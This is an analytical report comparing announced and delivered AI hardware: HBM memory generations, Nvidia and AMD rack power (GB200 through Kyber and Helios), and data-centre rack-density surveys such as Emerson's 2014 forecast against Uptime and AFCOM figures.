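Samsung and SK hynix discussed HBM3 at the Hot Chips conference in August 2016. *Next-Generation 3D Memory in the Works* (Feldman, 2016) reported that the first products were not expected until 2019 or 2020. Each stack would provide at least 512 GB per second of bandwidth, and Samsung planned to stack more than eight dies of at least 2 GB each. HotHardware's *Samsung HBM3 Gets Faster, Wider, More Efficient* gave the same dates and a capacity of 64 GB per package.

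SK hynix began mass production of HBM3 in June 2022, after Nvidia had finished evaluating its samples, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix to supply industry's first HBM3 DRAM to Nvidia*. Measured from the end of 2020, HBM3 was 18 months late. Its lead time had been 52 months, longer than that of any accelerator plan discussed so far. Samsung had stopped naming a year by 2019. Its presentation *Pivotal memory technologies enabling new generation of AI workloads* placed 512 GB per second at "202X" and added HBM2E between HBM2 and HBM3. Whether the 2016 dates count as a missed promise is debatable, since Smith warned at the time that the talks were not product announcements.

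The technical predictions were more accurate than the dates. The H100, the first Nvidia accelerator with HBM3, gets about 670 GB per second from each of its five working stacks, well above the predicted 512. Its dies hold 2 GB, as Samsung had planned, but its stacks have only eight layers, fewer than predicted. HBM3's delay affected forecasts of memory per accelerator less than it might have, because HBM2E provided the expected capacity on time. The 80 GB version of the A100, which used HBM2E, passed HotHardware's 64 GB figure in late 2020.

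### Samsung and 12-high HBM3E

HBM3 and its successors reached volume production within about a year of the first design or samples, but the firm that announced first did not always ship first.

| Generation | First design or samples | First volume production | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | October 2021 (SK hynix, design) | June 2022 (SK hynix) | 7 to 8 |
| 12-high HBM3E | February 2024 (Samsung, design) | September 2024 (SK hynix) | 7 |
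| 12-high HBM4 | March 2025 (SK hynix, samples) | first quarter 2026 (Micron, Samsung) | 10 to 12 |
| 12-high HBM4E | May 2026 (Samsung, samples) | none reported by late October 2026 | at least 5 |

Samsung was the first of the three makers to announce a 12-high HBM3E design and the last to sell it to Nvidia. SK hynix began mass production of its 36 GB version in September 2024, and Micron followed in early 2025, according to a TrendForce news report. Samsung repeatedly failed Nvidia's tests over that period and passed only after Jun Young-hyun, who took over its semiconductor division in 2024, met Nvidia's leadership and ordered a redesign of the DRAM die. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months* dated the approval to September 2025. The news came from industry sources. RCR Wireless' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval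 for HBM3E chips* forecast only small shipments at first, because Samsung was the third supplier in line.

By then the approval was worth less to Samsung, because SK hynix announced in the same month that it had finished developing HBM4. The delay did not hold up Nvidia's products. The first B300 racks reached a customer two months before Samsung's approval, so SK hynix and Micron must have supplied the memory. One supplier's failure therefore matters less to a forecast of accelerator output than whether the others have spare capacity, which they did not always have later.

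### HBM4 and a moving target

JEDEC (2024) said in July that its committee had reached initial agreement on HBM4 speeds of up to 6.4 gigabits per second on each data wire, but by September 2025 Nvidia's request had reached 10 gigabits per second. TrendForce warned that month in *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) that Nvidia might abandon the upgrade, or use different grades of memory in different products, if supply fell short.

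TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026) reported that the next increase, to more than 11 gigabits, had forced all three suppliers to change their designs and submit new samples. TrendForce now expected mass production to start between late in the first quarter of 2026 and early in the second. It also attributed the delay to strong demand for Blackwell, which had led Nvidia to order more HBM3E and revise Rubin's production schedule, giving the memory makers time to refine HBM4. In February, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that all three would pass validation by the second quarter, with Samsung first.

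Nvidia disputed that there was a delay. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company's memory partners were "on track for production shipments in the second half of this year", according to *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*. Both accounts can be right, because TrendForce's date was for the start of production and Nvidia's was for shipments.

The timing of HBM4 differed by supplier. Micron began volume shipments in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung started mass production early in the year. *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* (Shaik, 2026) describes Samsung's production as memory for Vera Rubin. SK hynix was later, reporting in its third-quarter results that HBM4 shipments "began in earnest" that quarter and that it expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth (SK hynix, 2026). This matches *SK Hynix reportedly delays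 HBM4 mass production* (Tsai and Hsiao, December 2025), which reported a delay from the end of the second quarter to the third.

TrendForce's window was about right for two suppliers but a quarter too early for SK hynix, which matters most for volume. JPMorgan projected that SK hynix would supply 54% of Nvidia's HBM in 2026, according to the Korea Times. A forecaster who dated HBM4 supply from the first supplier's announcement would have counted too many stacks in the first half of the year.

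TrendForce's warning about the speed also came true in September 2026, when Nvidia cut Rubin's bandwidth. The suppliers had already redesigned their parts to reach the higher speed.

Samsung's progress with HBM4 also weakens the claim by Patel and colleagues that the company promotes ambitious technology and then fails to deliver. Samsung chose a newer DRAM process for HBM4 than its rivals did and made the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of the stack, in its own factories. TrendForce credited both choices for Samsung's early lead in Nvidia's tests.

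### HBM4E at the end of 2026

HBM4E is further along than HBM4 was at the same point before its first product, but no supplier has announced volume production. Samsung shipped samples in May 2026, and SK hynix shipped its own in June, on schedule by its own account (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*). An industry official told the Korean press in June that neither company had claimed to have passed a customer's tests.

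In October the Korean newspaper Hankyung reported that Samsung's 12-high, 48 GB HBM4E had passed Nvidia's tests at the end of September. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026) said that Samsung had not confirmed this, and listed the part's speed as 14 gigabits per second per wire, with room to reach 16. Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie* added that no contracts, volumes or production date were known. SK hynix told investors on 28 October that its own qualification was proceeding on its customers' schedule.

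If HBM4E takes as long as the earlier generations in the table, it will reach volume production between December 2026 and May 2027, in time for accelerators due in the second half of 2027. Two things could change this. Nvidia plans a custom version, NVHBM, that moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die. A supplier that has qualified a standard part would have more work to do, although Shaik expects Samsung to have an advantage with the custom version. Nvidia may also buy less HBM4E than the suppliers have prepared for. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, reported that both companies aimed to ship 8-high stacks of the older HBM4 in volume from the second quarter of 2027, as Nvidia reconsidered the memory for Rubin Ultra.

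### The DRAM shortage and the price of making HBM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. Because TSVs take up space, SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, according to Patel and colleagues. HBM therefore holds only 54% as many bits in the same area of silicon, and bonding losses at the rates calculated above for 12-high stacks reduce that to between 37% and 48%. To bring in the same revenue from the same silicon, HBM has to sell for roughly two to three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, before counting the cost of stacking.

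Until 2025, HBM3E sold for much more than server DDR5. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) describes how the gap narrowed. Nvidia opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, while buyers still had more bargaining power, and early HBM3E prices for 2026 came out well below those of 2025. From the third quarter, cloud companies deployed more AI servers than expected, built up stocks of server DDR5 and began planning their purchases for 2026 and 2027. Supply could not keep up, and DDR5 contract prices rose sharply in the fourth quarter. TrendForce expected HBM3E's price premium over server DDR5 to fall from four or five times to one or two times by the end of 2026, and reported that some suppliers were already moving capacity to DDR5.

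The timing of contracts made the swing larger. Buyers and suppliers settle most HBM prices a year ahead, so in a boom HBM keeps last year's price while ordinary DRAM prices rise every quarter. By October 2026, HBM had apparently become less profitable than ordinary DRAM. SK hynix's finance chief said the company had agreed 2027 prices with its main customers, and that the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow because these prices reflected HBM4's higher value, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). Higher HBM prices would narrow the gap only if HBM were the less profitable of the two.

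This gives memory makers a reason to hold back on HBM even when the technology works. Centrum.cz relayed reports that SK hynix had put off buying stacking and packaging equipment for HBM4 until 2027, and suggested that the cause was either an unsolved technical problem or a preference for ordinary DRAM. But according to *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"* (박, 2026), the company told investors that it would bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, and that yields were stable enough for it to raise its target and revise its production plan. The company's on-the-record account deserves more weight, though it has an interest in sounding confident.

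Suppliers also have reasons to keep making HBM. TrendForce argued in February that a maker that skips a generation risks losing its place in the next one. SK hynix has also committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 in long-term agreements with 14 customers, and it described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). It expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, because new factories take years to build and each new manufacturing process is harder than the last. A seller negotiating multi-year contracts benefits from predicting a shortage, but prices have risen since late 2025.

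The shortage changes what customers order as well as how much they can get. SK hynix's managers described customers' move from 12-high to 8-high stacks as a way to get more stacks out of the same total capacity, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. In their example, a customer moves from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E, and each stack's capacity falls only from 36 to 32 GB because the HBM4E dies are denser. An 8-high HBM4 stack would hold 24 GB. If the shipments Wang describes go ahead, stack height will fall from one Nvidia product to its successor for the first time since the company adopted HBM.

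## Announced and delivered rack power of AI systems

The power of Nvidia's racks has risen with every generation, although memory per package may soon fall from one product to the next. Nvidia announced its first 72-package rack at about 120 kW, and the companies that build the rack later rated it nearer 130 kW. The Rubin rack draws up to about 220 kW, and Nvidia has promised one that draws 600 kW.

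### From H100 servers to the GB200 rack

Until 2024 Nvidia sold servers and left the rack to the buyer, so it had no announced rack power to compare with what was delivered. Its own air-cooled server with eight H100s, the DGX H100, has a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a paper on how one operator planned its power, lists a budget of 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s. That is 13% below the 20.4 kW rated maximum of two DGX H100s, which hold the same number of GPUs, though the operator's servers may differ from Nvidia's.

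The GB200 NVL72, announced in March 2024, put 72 Blackwell packages and 36 central processors into one cabinet cooled mostly by liquid. Nvidia now fixed the number of packages per rack, which determines most of the rack's power. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* reported a load of 120 kW. A reference in *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing power swings during training, ties Nvidia's 120 kW to FP4 performance (arithmetic on four-bit numbers), so the figure may describe one kind of work and not the rack's maximum.

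The server makers that build the rack gave higher numbers than Nvidia's 120 kW. HPE lists 132 kW, of which liquid removes 115 kW and air 17 kW. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kW, which is 4% to 13% above Nvidia's figure. HPE's figure may be the capacity of the power supply rather than the rack's power draw. Supermicro's rack has eight 33 kW power shelves, or 264 kW in total, but the datasheet lists their total as 132 kW, presumably because half of them are spares. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) also gives 132 kW as what the rack's two power paths can handle.

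Adding up the parts shows why 120 kW was tight. According to *AI Load Dynamics*, each GB200 board, with one processor and two Blackwell packages, can draw 2,700 watts, so 36 boards can draw 97 kW. The nine trays of switches that connect the packages add about 15 kW, if each draws the 1.7 kW that *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) assumes for lack of a published figure. That leaves less than 8 kW for network cards, storage, fans and the electricity lost in the power supplies. A loss of only 3% in the power supplies would use about half of that remainder. Chu and colleagues put each board at about 3,000 watts, which would bring the boards and switches alone above 120 kW.

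The GB300 rack, which carries Blackwell Ultra, caused no such surprise. Nvidia raised the power limit of each package from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Across 72 packages that adds 14 kW, which raises the rack's power from 120 kW to about 134 kW. The optical-switching paper cites Nvidia and Lenovo for 135 kW. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid cooling and 18 kW of air cooling, a total of 136 kW, and HPE gives a range of 132 to 140 kW. For this second generation of the rack, the figures from Nvidia and the server makers agree to within 4%.

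### Vera Rubin and the sources of the increase

Nvidia does not seem to have announced a power figure for the Vera Rubin NVL72. The optical-switching paper stated in November 2026 that none had been published, although Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* had already reported deliveries. The available figures come from analysts and server makers. Chu and colleagues gave 180 to 220 kW in February 2026, depending on the setting, and Hashrate Index gave slightly higher figures of about 190 and 230 kW. The commonly quoted 225 kW is between the two estimates for the performance setting.

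Two larger numbers describe the equipment around the rack and are easy to mistake for its power draw. Nvidia's reference design has four 110 kW power shelves, one of them a spare, so they could deliver 330 kW. IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026) reports that Nvidia's current rack specification, MGX 1.2, supports up to 250 kW. That limit matches the capacity of the busbar, the copper rail that distributes current inside the rack, which carries 5,000 amperes at about 50 volts. A forecaster would overstate the rack's draw by 50% using the 330 kW figure, or by 14% using the 250 kW figure.

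| Rack | First figure from Nvidia | Later figures | Later ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, air-cooled | 20.4 kW (rating of two DGX H100 servers) | 17.7 kW (an operator's budget) | 0.87 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 125–135 kW (Supermicro), 132 kW (HPE) | 1.04–1.13 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 136 kW (Lenovo), 132–140 kW (HPE) | 0.98–1.04 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | none | 180–220 kW (Chu and colleagues), 190–230 kW (Hashrate Index) | – |
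| Kyber | 600 kW | not yet shipped | – |

Rack power rises by 85 kW from the GB300 (135 kW) to Rubin (220 kW), and most of the increase comes from the chips. Rubin's power limit is 2,300 watts per package, 900 more than Blackwell Ultra's, which adds 65 kW per rack. Nvidia also doubled the number of switch chips from 18 to 36. If that doubles the power of the switch trays, as the optical-switching paper assumes, it adds another 15 kW. The remaining 5 kW or so has to cover twice as many network cards per package and any extra conversion losses, minus the power saved by removing the fans from the compute trays.

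Power losses would have grown much faster if Nvidia had kept Blackwell's wiring, which supplies boards at 12 volts. The loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current. A Rubin board draws about 4,800 watts, which requires 400 amperes at 12 volts but 96 at 50 volts. Chu and colleagues calculate that the higher voltage cuts the loss by a factor of 17, which is why Nvidia now feeds 50 volts directly to the board.

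Analysts also underestimated the chip's power limit. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues projected 1,800 watts per Rubin package, which is the limit in the efficiency setting, Max-Q. The performance setting, Max-P, allows 2,300 watts, or 28% more, which adds 36 kW per rack from the accelerators alone. Software sets the limit, and buyers can choose any value up to 2,300 watts, so Rubin's rack power depends partly on the customer. Chu and colleagues say that Max-P raises rack power by about 20% for a much smaller gain in speed, and that several cloud companies and AI laboratories already run their accelerators below the maximum. With 100 megawatts for racks, a buyer could power 555 racks at 180 kW each but only 454 at 220 kW.

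The operator in the cluster-planning paper made the same choice with the GB200, capping each package at 960 watts, 80% of the maximum, because that gave the most computing per watt. Its 36-package racks had a budget of 49.6 kW in one plan and 56.2 kW in another. The lower figure presumably reflects the cap. Both plans allotted 118 MW to racks, enough for about 86,000 packages at the lower budget and 76,000 at the higher one. The paper puts the resulting gain in total throughput at around 11%. Two of the lower-budget racks, with 72 packages between them, have a combined budget of 99 kW, a quarter less than HPE's nameplate power for an NVL72.

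Power budgets don't measure what a rack draws, and public measurements of a whole NVL72 rack under load are hard to find. Vendors' nameplate figures rose slightly after the announcement, but at least one large operator planned for much less than either the announced or the later figure. Rubin may narrow that gap. Its boards let the processor and the accelerators share the 4,800 watts, so the processor can use power that idle accelerators leave free, which keeps a busy rack closer to its limit.

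### Why the GB200 racks were late

The GB200's power figure was off by about a tenth, but the rack caused bigger problems in the factory and the data centre. Many sites could not supply or cool more than 100 kW in one cabinet, so Nvidia also sold a version split across two racks of 36 packages each. *AI Load Dynamics* gives 73 kW for one of these racks, or 146 kW for the pair, so buyers with older buildings got lower density but used 11% more power in total than with the single rack.

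The rack also had roughly 5,000 copper cables at the back connecting the packages to the switches, and according to Chu and colleagues they failed often enough to matter at scale. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, also say that this backplane had many reliability problems while production was ramping up. Inside each compute tray, workers had to fit delicate cables into a cramped chassis, where a scratch could ruin a connection. The Rubin redesign removed the tray cables, and Huang said in January 2026 that assembling a tray would take five minutes instead of two hours. Nvidia had promised volume deliveries of the GB200 rack in 2024, but they began in the first half of 2025.

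Ibarra and colleagues expected Rubin racks to ramp up much faster than Blackwell racks, since Nvidia had simplified the trays and learned from Blackwell's backplane. The rate of more than 1,000 racks a month that Nvidia claimed in December supports their forecast. Adding 1,000 racks a month at 220 kW each requires 220 MW of new power monthly, before cooling, so a shortage of ready buildings could now limit deliveries as much as faulty cables once did.

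### Kyber as announced and as shown

Kyber, the planned successor to the Oberon rack, would be a much larger step. In March 2025 Huang promised a rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages and 576 compute dies, drawing 600 kW, for the second half of 2027. According to Data Center Dynamics, he said each rack would contain 2.5 million parts. Nvidia claimed 14 times the performance of the GB300 rack. Kyber would use about 4.4 times as much power, so the claim implies roughly three times as much computing per watt.

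Nvidia had changed the design by GTC 2026. Patel and colleagues describe a rack with 36 compute blades, each holding four packages and two processors. The 2025 prototype had 72 blades, each holding two packages and two processors. The new rack, renamed NVL144, still has 144 packages but only 72 processors, down from 144. The hardware on display was a Rubin prototype, and Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to redo it for Rubin Ultra.

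The reported switch to Rubin Ultra packages with two compute dies casts more doubt on the 600 kW figure than anything above. A Rubin rack drawing 220 kW uses about 1.5 kW per die, including its share of switches and losses. At that rate, 576 dies would need about 880 kW and 288 dies about 440 kW. Nvidia gave the 600 kW figure before it raised Rubin's power limit and before the reported package change, so the delivered rack could draw more or less than that, depending on Rubin Ultra's own power limit.

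### The reported delay to 2028

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than twelve months, to 2028. The obstacle was the midplane, a large circuit board between the compute blades and the switch blades that carries every link between accelerators in the rack. Nvidia wants the board because the alternative would need more than 20,000 cables, four times as many as Blackwell's backplane. Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that describe three 26-layer sections pressed together into a 78-layer board of nearly a square metre. The gaps between its copper traces are 25 micrometres or less, and its electrical properties must stay within 5% of target or the signals degrade. The midplane avoids the assembly problem that troubled the GB200, but few factories can make it.

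Nvidia's fallback, NVL72x2, joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper. Nvidia dropped it after cloud customers objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. The system of eight Oberon racks joined by optical links will probably also be late or appear only in small numbers. SemiAnalysis does not expect switches with built-in optics to be ready for production before Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. It concluded that Nvidia had no proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra packages in 2027 than one Oberon rack holds.

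Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", without mentioning Kyber. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, treated this as a denial of the delay. Three days earlier, Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*, had quoted supply-chain sources in Taiwan who thought the delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its dominance or the server supply chain. Their view is consistent with SemiAnalysis's, because Rubin Ultra can ship on time in Oberon racks while Kyber is late. Patel and colleagues had listed an Oberon version of Rubin Ultra in March, before any report of trouble.

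SemiAnalysis has a mixed record on such claims. In February Chu and colleagues predicted that the first Rubin packages would have about 20 TB per second of memory bandwidth instead of the advertised 22, and in September Nvidia cut its figure to 19.2. They also wrote that Micron was effectively out of the running to supply Rubin's memory, but Micron announced volume shipments a month later. The Kyber report names a specific part and a cancelled product, which makes it easier to check than most, and Nvidia had good reason to rebut the details if they were wrong. A delay is more likely than not.

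Little has come out since to settle the question. In August, TrendForce forecast that Rubin Ultra would make up a small share of Nvidia's 2027 rack shipments, which could reflect a late Kyber, the unsettled memory design, or both. In December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, which is unrelated to the delayed rack. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026), it is a Vera Rubin NVL72 redesigned for satellites at about a third of the size and weight, with a launch planned for 2027. Anyone who tracks Nvidia's roadmap by product name could mistake it for the Kyber rack arriving on time.

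Kyber has no score yet because its promised window runs to December 2027. If it ships during 2028, the slip will be 1 to 12 months under the scoring rule. That is less than SemiAnalysis's "more than 12 months" because the rule counts from the end of the window. The count of 144 packages would score 1.0, and the count of compute dies would score 0.5 if the two-die package is real. A forecast for 2027 should put Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. If those racks keep the present busbar, they can draw at most 250 kW, or about 3.5 kW per package including its share of the rest of the rack's power.

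### What a 600 kW rack needs from a building

Air cannot cool a 600 kW rack like Kyber. HPE's version of the GB200 rack removes 13% of its heat with air, and the same share of Kyber's heat would be 77 kW, more than half of what an entire GB200 rack produces. Rubin's compute trays already have no fans and use only liquid cooling, and Kyber uses liquid cooling by default.

The amount of liquid follows from the heat and from how much the coolant may warm up:

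flow = heat ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise)

Rubin accepts water at 45°C, and Chu and colleagues expect it to return at no more than 65°C, a rise of at most 20 degrees. Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so at the full rise a 220 kW rack needs about 160 litres a minute and a 600 kW rack about 430. Pumping units in the row of racks transfer this heat to the building's water loop. Chu and colleagues put the capacity of the largest units at about 2 megawatts, enough for three Kyber racks at 600 kW each. Operators want to keep the present ratio of about ten racks per unit. For Kyber, that would require 6 megawatts, the top of the range Chu and colleagues expect future units to reach.

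Delivering the electricity is the harder problem. At the 50 volts that Oberon racks use, 600 kW takes 12,000 amperes, more than double what Rubin's liquid-cooled busbar can carry. The power shelves would also take up too much room, since seven of Rubin's 110 kW shelves (six working and one spare) would occupy 21 of the 42 to 48 height units in a typical rack.

Nvidia's answer is to distribute direct current at 800 volts. Because the voltage is 16 times as high, the current for 600 kW falls to 750 amperes and the loss in any given conductor falls by a factor of 256. The equipment that converts the grid's alternating current can then move to a separate cabinet or another room. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, specifies conductors at plus and minus 400 volts, which gives the same 800 volts between them. Both designs require new converters, cables and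 protective equipment in the building, most of which must be planned before construction.

Some of that work can start before Kyber arrives. Chu and colleagues describe Rubin racks fed from an 800-volt power cabinet, with shelves inside the rack that step the voltage down to 50 volts. IT-Online reports that the company Visionbay introduced an 800-volt design for Rubin sites in October 2026. An operator who builds this way can use the hall for Oberon racks now and keep the option of Kyber. An operator who built only for Kyber, based on the 2025 keynote, would have a hall designed for 600 kW racks but no racks of that density to put in it for perhaps a year.

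### The forecast of megawatt racks

In February 2026 Chu and colleagues wrote that cloud companies were developing power equipment for a roadmap of 1 megawatt per rack "in the next couple of years". If that means February 2028, the lead time is 24 months and the forecast can't be checked yet. The densest Nvidia rack in volume production at the end of 2026 draws 220 to 230 kW, less than a quarter of 1 megawatt.

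The forecast looks unlikely to come true on time, mostly because of SemiAnalysis's own later report. If Kyber slips to 2028, the 600 kW rack will arrive no earlier than the date implied for the megawatt rack. Growth so far also suggests a later date. Rack power grew from 120 to 220 kW, about 40% a year, between the first volume deliveries of the GB200 rack in early 2025 and Rubin's in late 2026, and at that rate a megawatt rack would arrive around 2031. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a new rack design could exceed it, as Kyber was meant to. But a megawatt rack with 144 packages would draw 6.9 kW for each package and its share of the rack, more than twice Rubin's 3.1 kW.

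The forecast can still be useful to someone who plans buildings. Power equipment rated for a megawatt may well be on sale by 2028, and operators may install it early to avoid rebuilding later. But equipment ratings should not be used to predict how much power racks will draw. A multi-rack system also should not be counted as one rack. The eight Oberon racks in Nvidia's optically linked design would together draw about 1.8 megawatts if each drew as much power as a Rubin rack.

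### AMD's Helios

In June 2025 AMD announced Helios, a 72-package rack and the first it sold as one machine, and promised it for 2026. In 2026 SemiAnalysis claimed that mass production of the MI455X, the accelerator inside Helios, would slip to 2027, with only small numbers in the second half of 2026. Killian (2026), in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total*, quotes AMD's Anush Elangovan as replying, "BS. Right on target for H2 2026." Killian notes that "shipments" could mean anything from early chips for chosen customers to volume deliveries, so both sides could be right.

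AMD met the date it had promised. Based on the third-quarter shipments AMD reported, the slip is minus three months, the same as for the MI455X. Based on Supermicro's deliveries of complete racks, which began in November, it is about minus one month.

Most of the volume will still come in 2027, as SemiAnalysis had said. OpenAI's Sachin Katti expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" starting towards the end of 2026 and to speed up through 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. Anthropic's order for up to two gigawatts of AMD accelerators starts in the first half of 2027. A forecaster who took AMD's on-time launch to mean a large addition to 2026 compute would have counted many of those racks a year early.

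Helios is harder to assess on power than on dates. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported a comparison in which AMD claimed 15% more compute, 50% more memory and 50% more bandwidth to the network outside the rack than Vera Rubin, but gave no rack power. Rack power matters because AMD's customers order in gigawatts. If Anthropic's two gigawatts all went to racks, they would power 10,000 racks at 200 kW each or 8,000 at 250 kW, a difference of 144,000 accelerators.

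## Rack density surveys and trend lines as forecasts

Some forecasts of rack power and accelerator memory don't use vendors' product plans. Data centre operators report their current and expected rack density in surveys, and analysts extrapolate past growth. Neither group has a product to sell on the date it predicts, though some of them sell the power and cooling equipment that dense racks need.

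### The 2014 forecast of 52 kW per rack

The best-known survey forecast comes from Emerson Network Power, a maker of power and cooling equipment that later became Vertiv. For *Data Center 2025* (2014), the company surveyed the industry online and collected more than 800 responses. On average, respondents predicted that data centres would have an average power density of 52 kW per rack in 2025.

| Answer offered | 100 kW | 80 kW | 40 kW | 20 kW | 10 kW and below |
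|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 15% | 26% | 29% | 18% | 12% |

Weighting each answer by its share gives an average of 52.2 kW, so Emerson evidently averaged the answer labels. The result depends a good deal on the options offered. Average density was about 6 kW at the time, and a respondent who expected no change could only choose the lowest option. The median answer was 40 kW, and the two highest options, with 41% of the answers, accounted for more than two thirds of the average.

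Emerson called its own density forecast "extremely ambitious (and possibly unrealistic)". Its user group had recorded an average of 6 kW per rack in 2006, up from at most 1.5 kW in 2003, and almost no growth since. Data Center Knowledge's *What Will The Data Center of 2025 Look Like?* (2014) also noted that density had stayed flat despite long-held expectations that it would soar. Survey respondents seem to have expected density to grow again as it had from 2003 to 2006.

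Vertiv's *Data Center 2025* (2019) reviewed the forecast at the halfway point and concluded that the industry was "clearly not on a path" towards it. (The review misstates the figure as 55 kW.) Vertiv argued that averages no longer described the industry because density was now about extremes. It cited two findings from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators. In 2017, 9% of respondents had an average density of 10 kW or more, and in 2018 about a fifth had racks of 30 kW or more. The first figure describes typical racks and the second the densest ones, so comparing them does not show whether density grew. Uptime's share of sites with racks of 30 kW or more was lower in 2023, at 14%.

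### What operators reported

The newest survey is Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues' *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*. Uptime asked owners and operators, "What is the most common (modal average) rack density deployed in your data center?" and 679 answered. The average answer passed 11 kW for the first time, but it was 7.8 kW without the few sites whose typical rack exceeds 30 kW. The most common answer was still 4 to 5 kW. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that 69% of sites are below 10 kW and only 3% are at 50 kW or more.

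AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, reports much higher densities. *The Data Center Density Dilemma* (Kleyman, 2026) says the 2026 edition of AFCOM's survey found an average of 27 kW per rack, 69% more than a year earlier.

| Edition | Uptime, average of typical densities | Uptime, without high-density sites | AFCOM, average density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | over 11 kW | 7.8 kW | 27 kW |
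| 2025 | almost 9 kW | 7.5 kW | 16 kW |
| 2024 | 8.3 kW | 6.8 kW | 12 kW |
| 2023 | – | – | 8.5 kW |
| 2021 | – | – | 7 kW |

Part of the gap arises because the two surveys measure different things. The *2024 State of the Data Center Report* (Kleyman, 2024) describes AFCOM's figure as respondents' estimate of the mean density in their primary data centre, while Uptime asks for the most common density. A hall with 95 racks at 8 kW and five AI racks at 130 kW has a mode of 8 kW and a mean of about 14 kW. A few new AI racks can therefore raise AFCOM's figure without changing Uptime's, which moves only once AI racks outnumber the rest.

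The wording probably does not explain all of it. AFCOM recruited for the 2026 edition through an open link and offered a gift card to each of the first 100 respondents, according to Kleyman (2025), in *From The Desk of Bill Kleyman*. People who are installing dense racks may be keener to respond. Neither AFCOM's 2024 report nor the public page for its *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) gives the number of respondents. In a small sample, a handful of AI operators could account for much of the jump from 16 to 27 kW. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026), from a company that sells airflow products, calls the AFCOM figures a reality check because AFCOM's members run traditional data centres. But Uptime's sample is also mostly traditional, and its average is less than half as high. Uptime deserves more weight because it publishes its wording, number of respondents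 and full spread of answers.

Uptime's own figures are not comparable over long periods either. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2020* (2020) gave a mean of 8.4 kW, which excluded respondents above 30 kW, according to an Uptime Institute article on the survey. The 2026 figure of 7.8 kW also excludes dense sites, but it is an average of modes, so the lower number does not show that racks became less dense over those six years.

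On these measures the 2014 forecast was too high by a factor of between two and six. Uptime Institute (2025) found almost 9 kW, which gives a ratio of 0.17 under the scoring rule used for roadmaps. AFCOM's 2025 edition gives 0.31. The highest ratio, 0.52, comes from AFCOM's 27 kW figure, which belongs in the comparison because AFCOM closed that survey in November 2025. On Uptime's measure, a 2014 forecast that density would stay at 6 kW would have been closer, too low by a factor of 1.5.

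### Why the average says little about AI racks

The same forecast was too low for the densest racks. By 2025 Nvidia was shipping racks of at least 120 kW, more than the highest answer choice in Emerson's survey.

The two quantities can diverge because Uptime's survey counts each site once, whether it holds fifty racks or twenty thousand. In a hypothetical sample, 99 sites have 200 racks each at 8 kW, and one site has 2,000 racks at 130 kW. The average is 9.2 kW over sites and 19 kW over racks, and the one dense site uses 62% of the power. Real AI capacity is concentrated in a similar way. Uptime concluded in 2025 that AI training and other high-performance computing sat in relatively few sites, after more than 80% of operators said they had no rack above 30 kW.

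A survey that asks for the most common rack density also misses the AI racks in mixed buildings. In 2026, 13% of sites said their densest rack drew 50 kW or more, but only 3% said their typical rack did. So at about three quarters of the sites with such racks, most of the other racks draw less.

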